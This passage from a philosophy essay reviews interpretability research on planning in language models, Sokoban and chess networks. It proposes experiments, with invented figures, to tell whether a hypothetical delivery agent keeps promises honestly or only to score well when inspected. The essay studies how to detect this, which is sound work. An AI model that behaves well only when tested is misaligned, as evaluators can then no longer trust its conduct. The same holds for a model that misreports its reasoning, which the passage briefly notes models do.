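- **It guides action.** On Sunday evening, the traveler goes to the airport.

Researchers can look for these four roles in a network without first deciding whether its states have the sentence-like structure that Fodor required.

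### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it completes a rhyming couplet, it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The team used transcoder features to trace what led to the last word, and found that much of the computation happened at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted features for making comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

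The team confirmed this by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its ending. When they suppressed both rhymes and added a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

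The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

The "rabbit" features meet Bratman's criteria of guiding action and leading to a suitable means, the comparison, but it is less clear that they settle which word will end the line. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the line break, and the line can end with only one of these words. A person could consider both words at that point but could not coherently intend to end the line with each. The activity at the line break is therefore more like considering several words and favoring one than like having decided.

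### Writing towards a planned word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word from a model's activations does not show that the model planned it. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting like this takes no planning. They require a representation of the future word that meets two conditions:

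1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce the word later.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". If both are true, this is forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

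Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The right answer is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" has probably prepared for a word that starts with a vowel. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest, Qwen-3 14B, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

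In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and they activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off such planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five corrected many mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is far more common and models choose it by default.

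Hanna and Ameisen gave evidence against two simpler explanations. The first is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers boosted these features and held all the others fixed, most of the benefit disappeared, so the effect depends on intermediate steps. The second is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That would not explain why models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number comes after the verb.

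Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. Qwen-3 14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%, which showed forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the steered lines and asked the model to supply it, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The earlier words in these lines had changed, but the model produced the new rhyme no more often than when given the original line, so the changes had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

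The features suggest that this is because Qwen-3 14B usually begins the second line with little preparation, then retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line as it nears the end. Features that mark the approaching line ending trigger this retrieval. In a few couplets, though, the model prepares a short phrase, such as "in the night", just before writing it.

Maar and colleagues also found backward planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for two rhyme sounds and added it at a single position near the end of the first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the final rhyme, and had the model complete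 what was left. In every model, the new final word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so their models could find a rhyme by looking back at it, regardless of the second line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed that option, which makes their test more sensitive to small clues in the second line. Together, the results suggest that many models write lines that make a rhyming ending more likely, but the models in these studies seldom build a line around a particular word.

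A model may also plan in some tasks and improvise in others. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both represented "habit" in advance and affected the words leading to it. But the same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs by their second value, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to add an instruction containing the number 1, which denotes the second position in the programming language. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its tests.

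These models are all much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Planning became more common as the Qwen-3 models got larger, so it may not be rare when today's strongest models write couplets.

### Rhyme information that a model does not use

A model could carry information about a rhyme at the line break without using it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests for this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

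They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, any difference was too small to be sure of. Based on the probe results alone, larger models in all three families seem to prepare their rhymes at the line break.

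Ma and Rui then used activation patching on five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activity from the "fear" version into the "fright" version, either at the line break or at the last word, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They generated 20 completions for each pair.

| Model | Rhyme changed after patching the last word | Rhyme changed after patching the line break |
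|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

These figures are for patching every layer at once. Patching a single layer of Gemma-3-27B at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In its early layers, the information that affects the rhyme is at the last word of the first line, and at around layer 30 (of 62) it moves to the line break. The other models continue to use information from the last word while they write the second line. In the largest of them, information about the rhyme also reaches the line break, but there it has almost no effect on the rhyme the model produces.

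Five attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in a text to another, produced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui let the changed last word affect only these heads' output at the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity there in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

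With only five pairs of lines, the percentages are imprecise, and the plausible range for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference from the other models is much larger than this uncertainty. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

A probe that found the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B could therefore be mistaken for evidence of an intention, and so could the decoder that predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move in a maze. A causal effect on the rhyme does not establish backward planning either, because Ma and Rui measured how the line ended, not whether its earlier words prepared for that ending.

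### Routes in Sokoban

The most complete account of a plan inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works or a built-in procedure for searching through possible moves.

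In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For every square, they trained probes to predict which way, if any, the network would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes between boxes and targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predicted routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

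To test whether these routes guided the network, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations, adding the probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short route and its direction for moving along the long route at that route's first square. Doing this in the last layer made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions instead, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

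*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains how a closely related network builds its routes. Some groups of units in the network, called path channels, each represent a direction of movement. High activity at a square means a box or the player will move that way from there. Some path channels store moves for much later, so the network can keep a route for a second box while still pushing the first. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

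The weights between the channels do much of what Bratman describes:

| Role of an intention | Mechanism in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| Poses a problem of means | Partial routes extend from each box and each target until they meet |
| Filters the solutions | Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and removes it |
| Settles a question | Rival directions at the same square suppress one another until the strongest wins |
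| Guides action | The winning direction determines the next move |

The evidence fits Bratman's account least well on filtering. A wall removes impossible routes, but Bratman's filter also removes possible options that conflict with something else the agent intends. The network's choice between two good routes is a clearer case of settling a question than anything at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When two routes were equally good, one became slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. After the researchers cut the connections between the rival channels, both routes stayed active.

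Taufeeque and colleagues also found a difference between what training rewarded and what the network represents. The network lost a small amount of reward with every step, so training favored short routes, and the network usually takes them. But the activity in the path channels does not reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses a short route because its two halves meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network choose a longer one.

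Someone who only watched the network play might ascribe the maxim "when two routes lead to a target, I take the shorter, in order to save steps". On Dennett's view, this ascription could be right if it predicts the network's moves well enough. A representational realist should reject it, since nothing in the plan represents saving steps. The two views therefore disagree about a maxim's end in a real network that researchers understand unusually well. The common-cause view would support ascribing a preference for shorter routes, because the same mechanism produces it in every puzzle, but not the end of saving steps.

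### Finding a move and playing it

Early evidence that a network can look ahead came from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's separate search procedure, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. They used puzzles in which the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

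A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information. When Jenner and colleagues patched the activity at the square where the second move would end, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching squares not directly involved had much smaller effects. One attention head often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the earlier one.

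Later studies found further evidence of look-ahead in chess networks. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) gives evidence that the network processes moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, and more than one line of play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the transformer's computation down into readable tactical considerations, several of which it computes in parallel.

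But a network can work out a good line of play and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was a different one. Some of the right moves were immediate checkmates. In these puzzles, the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working normally, and the later moves of the winning line still affected the output.

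The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they steered the network against that preference, it played the correct move in 71.7% of these puzzles. The network also has a separate output that predicts who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move.

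In these puzzles, the network represents a line of play, follows its consequences and predicts that it will turn out better, but still plays something else. On Bratman's account, the winning line is an option the network considered, because the line never settled what the network would do. Researchers who looked no further than a middle layer could easily mistake it for an intention. The later preference for safety affects many positions, so it is a better candidate for the common cause behind a policy, though a network can tend towards safe moves without having safety as an end.

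### Whether a model has committed itself

In a guessing game, a person says "I'm thinking of an object" to announce that they have chosen one without revealing it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) points out that a chatbot may say the same sentence without having chosen anything. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well.

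Both answers start from the same conversation and the same activations. If those activations already encoded a choice of object, and the model used them to answer, it should name that object each time. Different answers are therefore evidence that it had not chosen one. The same answer every time would be weaker evidence that it had, because after twenty questions only one likely object may be left. A better test would be to look for a representation of the object before the first question, then change it and check whether the answers to later questions change accordingly. This would extend the two conditions for planning to a whole conversation.

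In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can tell an intended word from an unintended one. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added a representation of that word to Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

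The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This is some evidence that a model can keep a trace of what it was about to write and check its output against that trace. The check can also go wrong, since Claude accepted a word that Lindsey had chosen and gave a reason that had played no part in producing it. A model might therefore correctly report which word it intended while being wrong about its purpose in writing it.

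### From a plan to a maxim

A plan to end one line with "rabbit" is far more specific than a maxim. Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features seem simply to represent a word and are also active in other contexts. Such a feature is part of a plan because of when it is active and what it leads to. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B are more general, because they carried information about the rhyme in several couplets. They could help cause a policy such as "when I complete a couplet, I end it with a rhyme".

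There is less evidence that models have a general policy of planning ahead. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, acquiring separate mechanisms for different tasks. On the common-cause view, separate mechanisms justify ascribing several narrow maxims at most.

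The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention *with which* someone acts. Planning experiments mostly investigate the first, but a maxim also needs the second, because it includes the end of the action. When the researchers blocked "rabbit", Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". This is a hint that rhyming was the end. But when they added activity for "green", the model often wrote a whole line leading up to that word, even though it didn't rhyme. Someone who had chosen "green" in order to rhyme would drop it on noticing the mistake. The added activity may have been too strong for the model to correct, so this result doesn't show that rhyming was never the end.

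Even if a model planned a line, it might rhyme because the user asked for a couplet, because couplets usually rhyme, or because training rewarded poems that people liked. The plan for the line could be the same in each case. Similarly, Kant's two merchants could both decide on the fair price as soon as a child walks in and take the same steps to charge it, but for different reasons.

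## What findings would show that a network holds a maxim

Different maxims can lead to the same plan, so finding a plan inside a network does not show which maxim the network holds, or that it holds one at all. Philosophers have published criteria for when a network represents something and for when it has a belief. Much of this work also applies to maxims, but some of it needs changing because acting on a maxim involves an intention.

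### Criteria for representations and beliefs

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural:

- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property, so a probe can read the property from it on new inputs.
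- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Harding turns the criterion of use into an experiment. Researchers alter the network's activity so that every good probe for the property becomes less certain, while the readings of probes for other properties barely change. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about number should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output might be worse, but it would still be treating the subject as singular.

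Researchers could test for misrepresentation in a similar way. A model might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could change the activity until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If the model then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the misrepresentation helps to explain its error.

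Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a representation to count as a belief. A network can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The beliefs that researchers read from the network are mostly true on subjects where it should know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The beliefs fit together. For example, the network should not accept both a sentence and its negation, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
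- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading beliefs works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The network relies on the representation, in the role of a belief, to work out what to output.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein shows why a probe's accuracy is not enough by itself. Other researchers had trained probes to read from a model's activity whether a statement was true, and on common facts the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth itself.

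Herrmann and Levinstein do not list misrepresentation separately, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also omits it, and objects that Harding's criteria make every representation relative to a task, so an ascription can explain less. The objection matters especially for maxims, since a maxim of keeping promises should apply to more than one task.

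### From beliefs to intentions

Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between belief and intention with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he puts in his basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*). Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and an intention is like the shopper's list.

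An intention cannot be accurate or inaccurate. If an agent intends to deliver a parcel on Friday but delivers it on Saturday, it has failed, but its intention was not false. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) observes that work on representation has mostly focused on states that describe the world rather than states that shape what a system does.

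Researchers can look at what happens to a network's state when the world does not match it, rather than at the state's accuracy. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarizes Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's account of intention as choice with commitment. On this account, agents track whether their attempts succeed. When an attempt fails, an agent should drop the belief that it would succeed, but should normally keep the intention and try again.

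The test for coherence also changes, from whether the beliefs could all be true to whether the agent could carry out all its intentions. An agent need not intend every side effect it expects. A delivery agent might represent the fuel a van will use every time it plans a trip, even though using fuel is not part of its end.

The test for use needs the biggest change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that acquiring true beliefs should help a model whether it wants to tell the truth or to deceive, so researchers can look for a general improvement in performance. But an end determines what counts as doing well. If a delivery agent's end were profit, removing that end might make the agent earn less and keep more promises. So researchers have to predict which actions will change, not just that performance will get worse. They can replace one end with another, but they cannot correct an end as they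 would correct "verb" to "noun", because no fact about the case makes one end the true one.

### Seven conditions for a maxim

With these changes, the published criteria suggest seven conditions for ascribing the maxim "in circumstances C, I do A for end E":

1. **The network has distinct content for the circumstances, the action and the end.** If one state simply turned promises into deliveries, nothing in the network would correspond to one end rather than another. Testers can check this by varying each part separately. In the honest maxim, where the action is its own end, they should find that the network favors keeping the promise as such, and that its choice depends on no further purpose.

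2. **The parts are bound together.** The same concepts make up a different maxim if the means and the end change places. A probe that outputs the right arrangement may have supplied it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that reads only the past moves from Othello-GPT's activity and works out the board by using the rules that the probe itself has learned. A better test is to exchange the means and the end inside the network and see whether its choices change to match.

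3. **The state works as an aim, not as a belief or supposition.** Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes motivating action in combination with beliefs as part of the function of desires. If the agent learns that its van has broken down, it should stop believing that the parcel will arrive on Friday. If it still aims for Friday, it should look for another van.

4. **Changing the represented end changes the action and the means.** An end that affected neither would not be what the action was for. The means matter because different ends often recommend the same action. An agent that keeps promises for profit has a reason to find out whether a customer would notice a delay, whereas an honest agent does not need to know.

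5. **The same state operates across unlike cases.** Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because people could hardly read beliefs that a network stored differently for every sentence. For a maxim, the range of cases also shows how general the principle is.

6. **The network can fail to live up to the maxim.** Otherwise the ascription would be unfalsifiable. Testers should be able to find or create cases where the state is active but the agent breaks a promise, and explain why. If it misread the date, correcting its representation of the date should make it deliver on time. If a better offer tempted it, a smaller offer should have less effect.

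7. **The findings rule out rivals with a different moral verdict.** Rivals that share the verdict can stay undecided. For the delivery agent, the ones to exclude are the profit maxim and the test maxim.

*AI Wellbeing* orders theories of belief and desire by how much internal structure they require, and we can order the three views of maxims the same way. Interpretationism requires the least and representational realism the most.

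| Condition | Interpretationism | Common-cause view | Representational realism | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct content for each part | Only in the pattern of choices | For circumstances and action | Required | Good for circumstances, some for actions, little for ends |
| Parts bound together | Not required | Not required | Required | Good for facts in a text, not for doing one thing for the sake of another |
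| Works as an aim | In behavior | By producing the actions | Required | Some, for next moves, planned words and routes |
| Changing the represented end changes action and means | Not required | Only if the network represents the end | Required | Some for planned words, not for the purpose of a general policy |
| Same state across unlike cases | Not required | Required | Required for a general maxim | Some features affect many subjects, but they don't specify an end |
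| Can fail to live up to it | Required | Required | Required | Networks sometimes act against what they represent, but not against an established maxim |
| Rivals ruled out | Required | Required | Required | Not met |

An interpretationist doesn't have to find a representation of the end inside the network, but still has to show that the action depends on whether it serves that end. The evidence is weakest on this point. Researchers know much more about how networks represent their circumstances than about the ends networks act for, and the moral verdict often depends on the end.

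### An experiment on the promise-keeping agent

The imaginary delivery agent kept 118 of its 120 promises, which fits the honest maxim and the test maxim equally well. An experiment could distinguish the two maxims by combining changes inside the agent with changes to its situation. All the figures below are invented.

The testers first need a candidate representation of the agent's end. They make three copies of the agent and instruct each to keep its promises for a different reason: to meet its obligation to customers, to earn as much as possible, or to score well in inspections. The copies then handle cases in which keeping the promise serves all three ends. The testers train a probe to identify each copy's end from its internal activity. Because every copy is about to take the same action, the probe cannot use that action to tell them apart.

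The testers also need to check that the probe detects an aim, so they include texts in which the agent only reads about another courier's ends or supposes for the sake of argument that it has a certain end. If the probe gives the same reading for these texts, it is detecting the topic rather than an aim. To check that each copy has adopted its instructed end, they present cases in which the three ends would lead to different actions.

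Researchers then apply the probe to the original agent. If it detects "I owe this to the customer" whenever the agent has made a promise, the detected state is only a candidate for the agent's end, because an end learned in training may be represented differently from one given in an instruction. For the same reason, the agent could still have an end even if the probe found nothing.

Next, the testers replace the candidate state with the matching state from the copy that keeps promises for profit. They follow Harding's method to hold the circumstances fixed. Probes for the promise, its date, the customer's absence and the better-paid job should give the same readings before and after the swap, and random changes of the same size should have little effect. If the state represents the agent's end, the agent should now break promises when breaking them is profitable, keep the rest, and start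 checking whether customers are at home. The testers then repeat the swap with promises about refunds and secrets, which they did not use to train the probe.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that testers can use to rule out the rival maxims. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

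*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies this definition to language models. Suppose a user tells GPT-4 that they are having a heart attack, and its reply is to call an ambulance. If its advice changes when the user says an ambulance is already coming, by this definition GPT-4 intended to get the user to call one.

The testers can therefore guarantee the delivery agent a full score whether or not it keeps its promise. This is easier than convincing the agent that it isn't being tested, because the guarantee can work even if the agent is sure that it is. The testers can also guarantee the agent the same pay either way. The table gives the probability that the agent keeps a promise when a better-paid job comes up and the customer is away, on the assumption that an agent with the test maxim keeps promises in order to score well.

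| What the testers do | Honest maxim | Profit maxim | Test maxim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Guarantee a full score either way | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guarantee equal earnings either way | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Replace "I owe this to the customer" with the end of profit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that an agent with either rival maxim would not use the state for "I owe this to the customer", so replacing that state would not change what the agent does. Only an agent with the honest maxim is predicted to keep its promises under both guarantees but break them after the state is replaced.

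Suppose the agent does this, in 20 cases for each row. As in the earlier trials, there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw, so each part of the experiment can favor the honest maxim over the test maxim by a factor of only about 100. The agent might not have believed the guarantee of a full score, or the swap might have disrupted its promise-keeping in some other way. If these two flaws are independent, the two parts together favor the honest maxim by a factor of about 10,000. Someone who had thought the test maxim 100 times more likely should now think the honest maxim 100 times more likely.

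Ward and colleagues' definition of intention counts useful steps towards a goal as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans. The definition alone therefore does not show which outcome is the final end. If a merchant has two motives and either would be enough for him to act, the definition counts both as intended and does not show which one moved him.

Behavior reveals intentions in this way only if the agent pursues its goals well and the testers know what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that we can usually guess an animal's drives reasonably well, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both beliefs and drives are uncertain. The testers should therefore use separate probes to check whether the agent believes the guarantee.

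Before the experiment begins, each side should say what result would make it withdraw the honest maxim:

- **An interpretationist** should withdraw it if the agent believes that it will get a full score either way and then breaks its promises. The test maxim would predict the agent's behavior better, whatever the testers found inside.
- **A representational realist** should withdraw it if swapping the candidate end never changes the agent's choices, the same kind of swap works in the instructed copies, and a thorough search finds no other state with that content that affects the agent's choices. This holds even if the agent keeps every promise.
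- **A defender of the common-cause view** should withdraw it if every change that stops the agent from keeping its promises about deliveries leaves its promises about refunds and secrets unaffected. The agent would then have separate habits.

### When behavior and internal evidence conflict

The results might not point the same way. The three views give different verdicts on an agent that keeps its promises in every test of its behavior:

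| What the testers find inside | Interpretationist | Defender of the common-cause view | Representational realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent encodes "I owe this to the customer" but doesn't use it | It acts on the honest maxim | It acts on a general maxim only if something else is the common cause | This state is not its maxim |
| The agent still keeps its promises after they remove that state | It acts on the honest maxim | It acts on a general maxim only if one cause explains the actions | It depends on whether the state was producing the actions before |
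| One factor makes it keep all its promises, but nothing represents the rule | It acts on the honest maxim | It acts on a maxim of keeping promises | It conforms to the maxim without acting on it |

An agent that has read many stories about honest couriers might represent what it owes a customer without that affecting what it does. Similarly, Llama-3.1-70B carried information about a rhyme at the line break but barely used it there. People can also know that they owe something and pay it for another reason. The realist is right not to treat an unused representation as the agent's maxim. But a swap may also have no effect because it missed the form in which the rest of the network uses the information. Harding therefore recommends training several probes for the same property and checking that the change affects the output of all of them.

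A delivery agent might still deliver on time after testers remove the internal state thought to encode its maxim, because it does so by default. Similarly, the models that Hanna and Ameisen studied still wrote "a" without their planning features. The maxim would then make a difference only when the agent had something to gain from being late, so testers should remove the state in those cases.

If the agent still keeps its promises in those cases, a second state may be enough to produce the same behavior. Removing both states would show this, but it would not show which of them produced the behavior in the original agent. To find that out, the testers would have to trace what led to the decision in an unaltered run. The realist needs this evidence to judge moral worth. On the common-cause view, two such states might mean that the agent has two maxims that recommend the same action. An interpretationist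 has no reason to change the ascription, since the agent behaves as it did before.

The chess program brings its queen out early without representing that aim, so it follows a rule that is stated nowhere. For the delivery agent, the three sides could accept every experimental result and still disagree, because they disagree about what a maxim is. The testers' guarantees can narrow the disagreement. If the agent keeps its promises whatever outcome the testers guarantee, an interpretationist will say that it keeps them for their own sake, while a realist will say that it has no end at all.

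This matters less for whether the agent's conduct is permissible than for its moral worth, which depends on the agent's incentive. Permissibility is little affected because neither account implies that the agent breaks promises whenever doing so benefits it. A Kantian could therefore accept the common-cause view when judging permissibility but require something closer to realism when judging moral worth.

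### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious way to get this kind of evidence, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would take a full description of an AI system's computation and relevant facts about its environment, and list the AI system's propositional attitudes as they changed. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

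A log for the delivery agent might list keeping a promise and keeping a customer as goals without showing which was a means to the other. Chalmers suggests two extensions. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it, so it could show that the agent adopted one goal for the sake of the other. *Mechanism logging* would identify the internal processes responsible for each attitude, which could show whether promises about deliveries and refunds have the same cause.

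Chalmers does not think that thought logging requires a language of thought, so people on all three sides could use it. But they would understand its entries differently. An interpretationist could treat "Goal: I keep my promise" as a summary of the best interpretation of the agent. A Fodorian realist would accept the entry only if it corresponded to an internal representation with that content.

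No system yet keeps a complete log of a network's attitudes, such as its beliefs and intentions, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. One difficulty is that such a log could be infinite. Someone who believes that a parcel is in the van arguably also believes that it is in the van or on the moon, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time. This would capture the intention to make a particular delivery, but it could miss a maxim stored in the network's weights but not in use at that moment.

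Current methods are also much better suited to beliefs than to goals:

- **Causal tracing** finds the activity that matters most for a particular fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. It handles one prespecified fact at a time, and researchers have not extended it to goals.
- **Probes** need examples with known answers. Researchers can look up whether a chest in a simple game world contains a key, but they have no independent record of what a network is aiming at. Giving copies of an agent explicit ends provides such examples, though they may not resemble ends that the agent learned in training.
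- **Sparse autoencoders** can turn up things that nobody thought to look for. But in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, and it isn't clear that any of them pick out goals.
- **Written reasoning** is already in sentences and sometimes states a goal. But models often misreport why they gave an answer, and they leave out much of what influenced it.

Since Chalmers made this assessment in early 2025, researchers have found a preference for a next move in GPT-OSS-20B and a direction in Gemma that tracks how favorably the model regards a task. These findings could supply some entries about goals, but not the purpose behind those goals.

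An entry about a goal would also be harder to check than an entry about a belief. If a log records the agent's belief that the parcel is in the van, researchers can move the parcel, let the agent see this, and check whether the entry changes. To check an entry that the agent keeps promises because it owes this to its customers, they have to change the state behind the entry and see which promises the agent then breaks.
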